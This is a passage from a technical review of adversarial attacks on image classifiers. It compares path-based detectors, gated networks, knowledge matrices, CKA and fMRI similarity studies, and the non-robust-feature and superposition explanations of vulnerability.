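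An independent test gave more uneven results. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the path overlap to several networks, and also tried a variant that uses the sizes of the activations along the class paths. These are the AUC values on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Attack | VGG-16, overlap | VGG-16, activation sizes | ResNet-44, overlap | ResNet-44, activation sizes |
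|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.7 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 99.8 |
| PGD | 94.8 | 89.3 | 79.1 | 98.3 |
| C&W | 94.6 | 97.3 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| DeepFool | 92.6 | 96.3 | 87.6 | 85.4 |

On the ResNet-44, the overlap detects FGSM poorly, while the activation sizes detect it almost perfectly. FGSM's single large step in pixel space seems to change how strongly the usual neurons respond much more than which connections dominate, and a yes-or-no record of connections doesn't capture response strength. The two methods also use different detectors, which may explain some of the gap. For C&W and DeepFool, the activation sizes add nothing on this network.

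Gan and colleagues also built an attack to evade path-based detection by pushing an image's activations towards those of a clean image from another class. Matching only AlexNet's first three layers made the attacked images easier to detect than ordinary attacked images. Detection got worse as the attack matched more layers, but these attacks had no limit on the size of the perturbation. The mean squared change was 0.007. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about 0.08 per pixel, more than twice the common limit of 8/255. Matching every activation is also a stricter goal than matching the path, so an attacker who could target the path directly might need a smaller change. Gan and colleagues leave the search for such an attack to future work.

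### Networks with separate gates

A ReLU can also be seen as a gate that is open when its input is positive and closed otherwise. Each image opens a particular set of gates, and these control which routes through the network carry a signal. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) compared these sets in deep linearly gated networks. Such a network has two parts. One applies only linear operations to the image and determines which gates open. The other computes the scores through the open gates and receives no other information about the image, so an attack can succeed only by changing gates.

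They first trained fully connected versions, with four layers of 128 neurons, to tell two MNIST digits apart. For two images $s$ and $s'$, they calculated

$$\Psi(s,s') = \sum_{p} \Phi_p(s)\,\Phi_p(s'),$$

where $\Phi_p(s)$ is the pixel value at the start of path $p$ if every gate along the path is open, and close to zero otherwise. A path therefore counts only if it is open for both images. The table compares attacked images with clean images of their own digit and of the other digit. The values are base-2 logarithms of the total overlap, so a difference of 1 means twice as much.

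| Digits | Standard training, own digit | Standard training, other digit | Adversarial training, own digit | Adversarial training, other digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 23.9 |
| 3 and 8 | 26.2 | 26.9 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| 2 and 9 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 26.5 | 24.2 |

Rao and colleagues tested six pairs of digits. After standard training, the attacked images shared more open paths with the other digit in the pair than with their own, except in the pair 1 and 7. After adversarial training, they shared more with their own digit in all six pairs.

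One reason is that adversarial training makes the gates harder to flip. Each gate is open on one side of a flat boundary in image space and closed on the other. In the adversarially trained networks, many of these boundaries were farther from the images, and the attack flipped fewer gates.

### Gate overlap in the convolutional version

Rao and colleagues used a different measure for convolutional networks with four layers of 128 filters. For each gate, they counted the images of class 1 ($\Lambda_1$) and of class 2 ($\Lambda_2$) that open it. They divided the smaller count by the sum of the two and averaged this ratio over all gates that the two classes open often enough. As written, the formula gives 50% for two identical classes, but their tables give 100%, so they presumably rescaled the result.

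| Classes | Standard training, clean | Standard training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 59.7% | 78.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 85.9% | 87.2% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 81.4% | 75.7% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| T-shirts and sneakers | 44.4% | 65.3% | 67.4% | 73.5% |

The last row comes from Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and assumes the dataset's usual class numbering. Attacks generally raise the overlap between classes, and raise it more after standard training. Rao and colleagues write that this holds for every pair of classes, but some pairs that include the digit 8 are exceptions. In the standard network, the attack lowers the overlap between 3 and 8, and it raises the overlap of 8 with 0, 2 and 4 by less than in the adversarially trained network.

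The two "attacked" columns compare attacked images of one class with attacked images of the other. A rise could mean that attacked 0s open the gates of 1s, or that attacks open some of the same gates in every image. The path measure is better evidence on this point because it compares attacked images with clean ones.

Sharing gates between classes doesn't by itself make a network fragile. Under attack, the gates for T-shirts and sneakers overlap more in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one, yet it classified 49.8% of attacked Fashion MNIST images correctly and the standard one 0%. How far the gates move from their state on clean images seems to matter more than how much the classes' gates overlap.

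The experiments cover only MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate overlap is an average over all four layers, so it can't show in which layers the gates change.

### Knowledge matrices

As long as no gate flips, a ReLU network is just a linear map plus a constant. Near an image $x$, its class scores are

$$f(x') = J x' + c,$$

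where $J$ holds the gradient of every score with respect to every pixel and $c$ collects the effect of the biases. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, published in September 2026, studies how attacks change this local map. The map takes the form of a "knowledge matrix",

$$M(x) = \big[\, J\,\mathrm{diag}(x) \;\big|\; c \,\big],$$

with one row per class, one column per pixel value and a final column for the biases. Each entry is a gradient times a pixel value, and each row adds up to the class's score. If the truck score near an image is $2x_1 - x_2 + 1$ and the image is (3, 1), the truck row is (6, −1, 1), which adds up to 6. For an ImageNet classifier the matrix has 1,000 rows and 150,529 columns.

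An attack can change the entries a lot while the changes largely cancel in the sum. To measure this, Armenta divides the squared change in the scores by the squared change in the matrix:

$$A = \left(\frac{\|f(x')-f(x)\|}{\|M(x')-M(x)\|}\right)^2 .$$

If two entries of a row each rise by 1, the score rises by 2 and $A$ is 4/2 = 2. If one rises by 3 and the other falls by 2, the score rises by 1 and $A$ is 1/13, or about 0.08. If only one pixel changes and no gate flips, $A$ is 1.

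Armenta measured $A$ for six attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with 200 pairs of clean and attacked images for each combination of network and attack. The table gives the medians for four of the attacks.

| Network | PGD | FGSM | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.216 | 0.061 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.203 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
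| ResNet-18 | 0.338 | 0.093 | 0.055 | 0.015 |
| AlexNet | 1.72 | 0.453 | 0.168 | 0.099 |
| VGG | 1.25 | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.026 |

In the three deepest networks, the median $A$ stayed below 0.23 for all six attacks. This is surprisingly low because an attack is designed so that the effects of its pixel changes add up, which should give values well above 1 if the gates stayed fixed. The values are probably low because the attack flips many gates as it changes the image. Armenta proves that each flip changes the matrix by an amount whose rows add up to zero, so flips alter the local map without adding to the change in the scores. In a small test on VGG, pairs with more flips tended to have a lower $A$, with rank correlations of about −0.3 after accounting for the change in the scores, but the link between flips and low values remains a conjecture.

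The differences between attacks mostly reflect how far each one pushes the image past the decision boundary. The attacks ranked in much the same order on all six networks (agreement was 0.921, where 1 is perfect), but ranking them by the change in scores alone gave even closer agreement, at 0.975.

Armenta presents $A$ as a descriptive measure, not a validated statistic. It depends on using pixels as coordinates. The medians have no confidence intervals, and some are based on as few as 110 usable pairs. The attacks on AlexNet and VGG used weaker settings than those on the other networks. There is also no comparison with random noise, so it is unclear whether low values are specific to attacks.

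### Why activations are incomplete evidence

Armenta gives two reasons why comparing hidden activations can't fully describe what an attack does. The first is that the scale of the activations is arbitrary. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation but leaves the network's scores unchanged. This also doubles the neuron's sensitivity, as Zhang and colleagues define it, and generally changes the layer's cosine similarities.

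Rescaling neurons can have a sizeable effect on similarity scores. Armenta rescaled neurons at random in ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet without changing the networks' outputs. Centred kernel alignment, a common score for how similarly two networks represent the same images, fell from 1 to between 0.90 and 0.94. This doesn't affect gates or effective paths, because rescaling by a positive number never flips a neuron's gate and leaves the product of its activation and outgoing weight the same.

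The other reason is that the effect of activations on the output depends on the weights applied to them. Suppose two networks have identical hidden layers, and an image gives penultimate activations of (2, 1) in both. One computes the truck score with weights (1, 1) and the other with (2, −1), so both get 3. An attack then changes the activations to (2, 2) in both networks. The score rises to 4 in the first and falls to 2 in the second, although any comparison of activations before and after the attack gives the same result for both.

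Both arguments apply to activations considered without the weights. If the weights of a ReLU network are known, a full record of its activations shows which gates are open, and the local map can be computed from the weights and the open gates. A similarity score computed from activations alone leaves out this information.

Using knowledge matrices doesn't necessarily make attacks easier to detect. Armenta compared detectors based on knowledge matrices with detectors based on penultimate-layer activations, using an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. The activation-based detectors did better on all 16 attacks tested, with an average AUC of 0.918 against 0.798.

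## Similarity among images in convolutional networks and in human visual cortex

Most of the measures so far compare activations neuron by neuron. This works within one network but not between a network and a brain, because nobody knows which neuron in AlexNet, if any, corresponds to a given spot in a person's visual cortex. Neuroscientists instead compare relations among images, such as whether the activity pattern produced by a picture of a cat is closer to that for a dog than to that for a truck. Two small brain-imaging studies have used this approach to compare how people and networks respond to adversarial images. Machine-learning researchers use a closely related method on networks alone.

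### Comparing distances between images

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how different the activity patterns in one layer or brain area are for every pair of images in a set, either as a distance or as one minus a correlation. These values form a dissimilarity matrix, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes as square and symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal. Forty images, for example, give 780 pairs and therefore as many separate values. RSA then correlates these values with those from another layer, another brain area or an attacked version of the same images. As *Representational geometry* explains, comparing matrices removes the need to match voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a brain scanner measures, to the units of a network.

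Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations are (4, 0) for a cat, (4, 3) for a dog and (0, 3) for a truck. One attack swaps the two neurons' activations on every image. Another changes only the cat's activations, to (0, 2), which is close to the truck's.

| | Clean | Neurons swapped | Cat moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from cat to dog | 3 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Distance from dog to truck | 4 | 4 | 4 |
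| Distance from cat to truck | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Cosine of the cat with its clean activations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RSA: rank correlation with the clean distances | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| CKA with the clean activations | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |

Comparing the cat's activations directly gives 0 for both attacks. The distances distinguish the two attacks, because the swap leaves every distance unchanged and the second attack reverses their order.

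Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in the last row, also compares relations among images, but uses dot products in place of distances. Let each row of $X$ hold one image's clean activations and each row of $Y$ its attacked ones, after subtracting every neuron's average over the images. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{T},\, YY^{T}\rangle}{\|XX^{T}\|\;\|YY^{T}\|}.$$

Each entry of $XX^T$ is the dot product of two images' activations, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the products. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between two tables of image similarities. It ranges from 0 to 1, so it can't turn negative when the order of the distances reverses.

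Neither measure depends on which neuron carries a response. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) consider this an advantage of CKA, because the order of neurons is arbitrary in networks that start training from different random weights. It is a drawback when studying an attack on a single network, because each of the next layer's weights applies to a particular neuron. Swapping two neurons' responses could therefore change the network's answer completely while both scores stay at 1.

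A more realistic case is the circular attack of Su and colleagues, which pushes each class towards the next one on a list. In a fully collapsed layer, all class means are equally far apart. If the attack moved every image exactly onto the next class's mean, all the distances would stay the same, so RSA and CKA would both equal 1 even though the network got every image wrong.

### CKA between clean and attacked images

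In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) computed CKA at every layer between clean images and adversarial versions made with PGD. They used a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. In the ordinary networks, up to the first third of the layers showed hardly any change, but CKA fell to almost zero by the last layer.

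A CKA value near zero is consistent with an untargeted attack, which can move two images of cats into different wrong classes and so break up the groups. By the argument above, a circular attack could reduce accuracy as much while leaving CKA much higher.

The high values in early layers also call for some caution. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) points out that standard CKA has trouble detecting small-scale properties of a representation, and an adversarial perturbation is small in early layers. A CKA near 1 in these layers means that the large differences between images survive the attack, which is compatible with Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that early layers respond in a statistically different way to attacked images.

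After adversarial training, the network's representations of clean and attacked images stayed similar until about the last ten layers. That is a small part of the network, because Cianfarani and colleagues count every convolution, normalisation, activation and pooling step as a layer. Their adversarially trained Wide ResNet classified 98.2% of attacked training images correctly but only 44.2% of attacked test images, so the similarity measured at each layer may depend a good deal on which images are used.

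Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) confirmed the main result in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*. They found the same contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including in networks that had learned their features without labels by matching different versions of the same image. They also report that a closer match between clean and attacked representations, especially near the end of the network, is associated with greater robustness.

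Despite that link, CKA can't replace checking the networks' answers. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found, using CKA and several other similarity measures, that robust networks' representations are more alike than those of ordinary networks. But representations were more similar for images on which two networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed, according to the measures that cover all images at once.

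### Do different attacks rearrange images in the same way?

The comparisons above set each attack against clean images. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective*, also compared attacks with each other. They treat the images as points in a graph and link each one to the five others with the highest cosine similarity at that layer. If $a_k$ lists the strengths of image $k$'s links in one graph and $b_k$ those in another, the similarity of the two graphs is

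$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos(a_k, b_k).$$

An image that keeps four of its five neighbours contributes roughly 0.8 if the links are about equally strong. Dropping the weaker links is meant to remove noise from pairs of barely related images.

In tests on batches of 100 images with a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, similarity between the attacked and clean images fell with depth under all four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W). The attacks produced very similar graphs in shallow layers, but the graphs diverged in deeper layers.

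Chen, Lu and colleagues were surprised that targeted attacks diverged more than untargeted ones, even though every targeted attack had the same target class. They suggest that an untargeted attack only weakens the features of the original class, while a targeted attack also adds features of a new one, which allows for more differences.

Two other explanations seem at least as likely. The untargeted attacks succeeded on only 41% to 56% of the images, and the images that kept their labels probably kept many of their neighbours too, which would make the untargeted graphs look alike. The targeted attacks push all the images towards one class, where they crowd together, so tiny differences determine which five are nearest. Two attacks could therefore send every image to the same region and still give quite different graphs. Mikriukov and colleagues found shared directions when BIM, PGD and C&W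 had the same original and target class, which a graph of neighbours can't show. The divergence in late layers is real, but it is weak evidence that the attacks work by different mechanisms.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also fed the attacked images to three other VGG networks with different starting weights. The images fooled those networks too, but representations of the attacked images were much less similar across networks than representations of clean images. An attack can apparently carry over from one network to another without producing the same activations in the late layers.

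### AlexNet and three human brains

In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) applied RSA to AlexNet and to three people, one of whom was an author. They scanned the people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They first posted the study in 2018.

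The experiment used 40 ImageNet photographs of dogs, birds, cars, fruits and aquatic animals, each from a different category, and two altered versions of every photograph:

- A noise image, which looks meaningless to people but which AlexNet assigns to the photograph's class with a probability above 0.99. The researchers started from the average of all ImageNet images, $I_{mean}$, and used gradients to find the image $I$ that maximises $P_c(I) - \lambda\|I - I_{mean}\|^2$, where $P_c$ is the probability of class $c$.
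- An altered photograph, which people still recognise but AlexNet puts in a wrong class. The researchers added random values between −5 and 5 to the pixels, kept the change if it raised the probability of a chosen wrong class, and repeated this until that probability passed 0.5.

The researchers didn't use gradients to make the second type of image because images made that way looked identical to the originals, so a subject would in effect have seen the same photograph twice. AlexNet's results changed little when they tried the gradient version. The 2018 preprint says the altered photographs were made with gradients but gives the same findings. The published account is more specific and probably correct.

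To people, the altered photographs look more like the originals than the noise images do, but AlexNet classifies the noise images like the originals and the altered photographs differently. If activations follow the final classification, then at some layer of AlexNet the noise images should become more similar to the originals than the altered photographs are. The researchers built a 40 × 40 dissimilarity matrix for each type of image at each layer, then correlated the matrices.

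| AlexNet layer | Altered photographs and originals | Noise images and originals | More similar to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Above chance | Not above chance | Altered photographs |
| 3–6 | Above chance | Above chance | Altered photographs |
| 7 | Above chance | Above chance | No significant difference |
| 8 (output) | Above chance | Above chance | Noise images |

The similarity of the altered photographs declined with depth and that of the noise images rose, but the order flipped only at the output.

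Zhang, Duan and colleagues measured activity in four early visual areas, V1 to V4, and in the lateral occipital cortex, which responds more to intact objects than to scrambled ones. In all five areas of all three subjects, the altered photographs produced activity more similar to that for the originals than the noise images did. Similarity for the noise images exceeded chance in only 4 of 15 tests. They conclude that activity in the brain largely follows perception, while AlexNet's intermediate layers don't match its answers.

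### Why the contrast is weaker than it looks

AlexNet's mismatch is less strange than the researchers suggest. Layer 8 computes the output probabilities from weighted sums of the 4,096 activations in layer 7, so layer 7 must already contain everything that determines the answer. But the answer depends on only some directions in layer 7, while distances between images depend on all of them. The same is true of the last features of a ResNet-18.

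The output layer may be a poor basis for comparison. If the matrices at layer 8 were computed from the probabilities, the 40 clean photographs would be almost equally far apart, because the network gives each one a probability above 0.99 for a different class. A rank correlation would then depend on the tiny probabilities assigned to the other classes.

The brain result can be explained without perception. The altered photographs have nearly the same pixels as the originals, unlike the noise images, so an area that responded only to edges and brightness would give the same order of similarity. AlexNet's first six layers also give this order, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental difference between the network and the brain. These images can't separate the effects of pixels and perception, because that would require images that people perceive differently despite nearly identical pixels.

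The researchers also fitted models that predict brain responses to the original photographs from AlexNet's activations. Of the 120 models (one for each combination of three subjects, five brain areas and eight layers), 113 predicted responses to the altered photographs better than chance, while 111 did not do so for the noise images. AlexNet's layers and the brain thus both respond to the altered photographs much as they do to the originals.

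Three subjects is a very small sample. The paper reports an average statistical power of 0.818, just above the usual target of 0.8, but this figure is based on the effect in the same three people, and power is below the target in three of the five areas. The main significance tests resample points on the cortex within each person, so they provide little information about how much people differ.

The noise images may also have some meaning to people. In eight experiments, Zhou and Firestone (2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*) asked people to guess the label a network had given an adversarial image. Participants chose the network's label over alternatives more often than chance, even for images that earlier work had described as unrecognisable.

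### Gradient attacks and random noise in the scanner

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, used standard attacks and included a random-noise control, which many studies lack. Fourteen people viewed 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects in four versions: clean, attacked with PGD, attacked with C&W, and with Gaussian noise. The attacks were designed to make a VGG-19 classify every picture as "gibbon". They could change each pixel by up to 48 on the 0–255 scale, six times the usual limit, but PGD stopped as soon as it succeeded.

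In VGG-19, PGD and C&W strongly disrupted the similarities among images in the three fully connected layers. Gaussian noise had a weaker effect that spread across all layers, and it left the fully connected layers moderately similar to their clean state. This agrees with other evidence that the effects of attacks grow with depth more than those of noise, though Han and colleagues matched the noise to the attacks by eye, so the two may differ in size. The attacks also pushed all 48 pictures towards "gibbon", which removes much of what distinguishes them. Attacks with 48 different targets might change the similarities in the late layers differently.

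Participants pressed a button when two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. They were right 97.5% of the time for clean pictures, 97.7% for PGD, 96.6% for C&W and 99.2% for Gaussian noise. These differences were not significant.

The brain data are hard to interpret. The dissimilarity matrices for clean images had small negative correlations with those for the other three versions, even though those versions were the same images with some noise added. VGG-19's average matrix for clean images correlated with the brain matrices for PGD images in all six areas tested, with those for C&W images in three, and with those for clean images in none.

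Han and colleagues suggest that early visual cortex may represent adversarial noise differently without people being aware of it, and that a later stage of processing in the brain corrects the effect. A measurement problem is more likely. Earlier studies that they cite found that network features predict brain responses to clean pictures well. Their experiment did not find this match for clean pictures, so it provides little evidence about why the match appears for adversarial ones. Each subject saw each version of a picture only twice, for 0.3 seconds, and the researchers acknowledge a low signal-to-noise ratio.

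### What fMRI can and cannot support

Both studies can support the broad claim that images that fool a network don't produce an equally large change in the human visual areas they measured. Finer claims are harder to support because each voxel in these scans was 2 or 3 mm wide and covered a very large number of neurons. If an attack raises activity in some of these neurons and lowers it in their neighbours, the voxel's signal may hardly change.

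The fMRI data also have poor time resolution. The scanners recorded one volume every two seconds, and the blood signal lags several seconds behind the neurons. Zhang, Duan and colleagues note that their brain data probably mix the first pass through the visual system with feedback from later areas, and AlexNet has no feedback. fMRI would miss a disturbance that feedback corrected within a fraction of a second, so it can't confirm or rule out the correction that Han and colleagues propose.

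The largest obstacle is that the attacks were designed using AlexNet's or VGG-19's responses, not the brain's. For the brain, the images are at most transferred attacks, which many networks resist. In Cianfarani and colleagues' tests, images made to fool one ordinary Wide ResNet reduced the accuracy of other ordinary ones to 15% or less, but adversarially trained ones still classified at least 81% correctly. When the attacks targeted the adversarially trained networks directly, their accuracy was only 38% to 43%. A steady brain response to AlexNet's adversarial images is therefore no evidence that the brain would withstand an attack designed for it.

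Researchers still disagree about whether such attacks on people exist. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) maintains that human vision has no known adversarial examples in the strict machine-learning sense. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle perturbations do influence what people perceive. The two positions are compatible, because a perturbation can shift people's judgements slightly without making them mistake one object for another.

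A more direct test would design perturbations from a model of a person's own visual areas, much as Guo and colleagues did for single recording sites in monkeys. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) takes the first step by attacking models fitted to human fMRI responses to faces, bodies and scenes. It attacks only the models and notes that the effect of such targeted noise on real voxels is unknown.

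## Why small perturbations can move activations: overlapping and non-robust features

The experiments so far show how an attack's effects move through a network, but not why the network is so sensitive to the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument partly explains this sensitivity, since thousands of tiny pixel changes add up if they all push a neuron the same way. It doesn't explain what the network has learned that makes those particular changes matter.

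One explanation is that networks rely on real patterns in images that people don't notice and that small changes easily disrupt. Another is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and weakly activating several of them can look like activating a different one.

### Useful but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the case for fragile patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that remains true after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$:

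$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

Suppose that $y f(x)$ averages 0.8 for ear shape and an attack can lower this average by at most 0.1. At 0.7, the feature still points to the right class. For a faint fur texture, the average might be 0.3, and an attack might lower it by as much as 0.5, to −0.2, so that the texture points to the wrong class. Both features help on clean images, and ordinary training uses both. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the texture useful but non-robust.

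"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" treats a network's penultimate activations as its features. On this account, an attack moves an image's activations because some neurons respond to fragile patterns that the attack really has added or removed.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

If that is right, an attack from "dog" towards "cat" adds something that genuinely indicates cats. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues attacked all of an ordinary classifier's training images, pushing each towards a target class, and relabelled each image as its target. To a person, the resulting set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. They then trained a network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

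Each image had a random target in one version, while all images of a class had the same target in the other. The table shows accuracy on clean test images for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which has fewer, broader classes than ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets as labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
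| Attacked images, one fixed target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, a network that learned only from the visible objects would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. In the fixed version, it would get almost everything wrong, because it would have learned to call every dog a cat. The perturbations must therefore contain information that also identifies real cats.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that in the random version an attack may also add a faint trace of robust features, and calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy. This objection applies much less to the fixed version, where the robust features in each image point strongly to the wrong class.

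Ilyas and colleagues also removed fragile patterns from a training set. They changed random images until their penultimate activations in an adversarially trained network matched those of other training images, then gave them those images' labels. Ordinary training on the changed images produced a partly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues later repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Their network classified 42.2% of images correctly under PGD at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. But at 8/255 it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

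### Attacks that add no useful pattern

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability may have other causes. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with similar results (62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones). They then tried it with attacks designed to fool one network but not other copies of it, and networks trained on those images scored only 11.3% and 7.8%. These attacks, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, evidently add nothing useful about the target class.

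They estimated how common such bugs are among ordinary attacks. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 from different random starting weights, then compared the copies' average output for each clean image with that for its attacked version. They divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies also respond as if the class had changed, and a score near 0 means the attack exploits a weakness specific to the original network.

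Under targeted PGD at 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share was 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Most of the activation studies in earlier sections used attacks of about 8/255, so they probably included almost no bugs. Steinberg and Munro's attacks at 3/255 and the smaller C&W perturbations may well have included some.

Bugs are also easier to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to attacked images. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images designed not to fool the other copies kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the original label.

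### How overlapping features produce a false reading

Superposition offers a different reason for the sensitivity. The starting assumption is that each feature $i$ has its own direction $v_i$ in a layer, with length 1, and that the layer's activations are a weighted sum of these directions:

$$h = \sum_i a_i v_i .$$

Here $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Later layers can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product with its direction, which gives

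$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with two neurons can have only two perpendicular directions. A third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others.

Suppose such a layer represents wheels along (1, 0), fur along (0.5, 0.87) and leaves along (0.5, −0.87). The wheel direction has a dot product of 0.5 with each of the other two, and fur and leaves have a dot product of −0.5. The next layer suppresses interference by subtracting 0.5 from every reading and applying a ReLU.

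| What the image contains | Activations | Readings (wheel, fur, leaf) | After subtracting 0.5 and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| Fur and leaf, each at 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.1, 0, 0 |

On the clean image, the subtraction works and only fur remains. On the attacked image, fur and leaf largely cancel each other's readings, but both add to the wheel reading. Only the wheel reading remains, even though there is no wheel.

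With more features, each contribution can be much smaller. If 100 features each have a dot product of 0.1 with the wheel direction, activating each of them at just 0.1 gives a wheel reading of 100 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 1, as strong as a real wheel. If the 100 activations have random signs instead, the reading typically has a magnitude of about 0.1. Clean images rarely activate many overlapping features in the right proportions, but an attacker with access to the gradients can search for changes to the image that do.

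The risk depends on the sign of the overlap as well as its size. If the three directions were 120° apart, the dot product of each pair would be −0.5. Fur and leaf would then lower the wheel reading, and the ReLU would set the negative result to zero.

### Toy networks with controlled overlap

Researchers can test this mechanism exactly in small networks where they choose the features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained networks to compress many features into a narrow layer and reconstruct them. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper's conclusions about how much superposition explains vulnerability in real networks are tentative.

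Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the test with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons. They trained 30 networks that differed in how often each feature was present, because rare features seldom interfere and so can share directions more easily. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped once, where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, probably because the overlap within a pair is negative and a ReLU removes it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, though the trained networks were often more robust than expected from the superposition that remained.

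These networks reconstruct features rather than classify inputs. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy classification task. Each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. The correct answer can therefore be recalculated after an attack, which counts as a success only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct one.

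With fewer hidden neurons than classes, attacks succeeded. With as many hidden neurons as classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed. Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes at a fixed width, and measured accuracy under attack:

| Hidden layer | 1 class per neuron | 2 classes per neuron | 3 classes per neuron | 4 classes per neuron |
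|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five neurons | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Part of this decline may come from the task, since the scores of the top two classes are usually closer when there are more classes. The failed attacks on the wider network are therefore better evidence for overlap.

### Predicting the attack from the geometry

In a linear toy network, the best attack has a simple formula. If $W_e$ maps the input to the hidden layer and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the classifier's weights for the original and target classes, the perturbation of a given length that most favours the target is

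$$\delta \propto W_e^{T}(w_t - w_s).$$

The perturbations PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula's predictions for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But the formula holds for any linear network, with or without overlap, so the match mostly confirms that PGD finds the best direction.

The formula gives more information about which overlaps an attack uses. Stevinson and colleagues give an example of two networks, each with three classes in two dimensions. In both, class 1 lies along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 lies along (0.71, 0.71), an attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. If class 3 lies along (0.71, −0.71), the proportions are −1, 1 and −1.41. The input for class 3 then changes most, although the attack is between the other two classes, and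 a perturbation of the same length shifts the scores 1.41 times as far.

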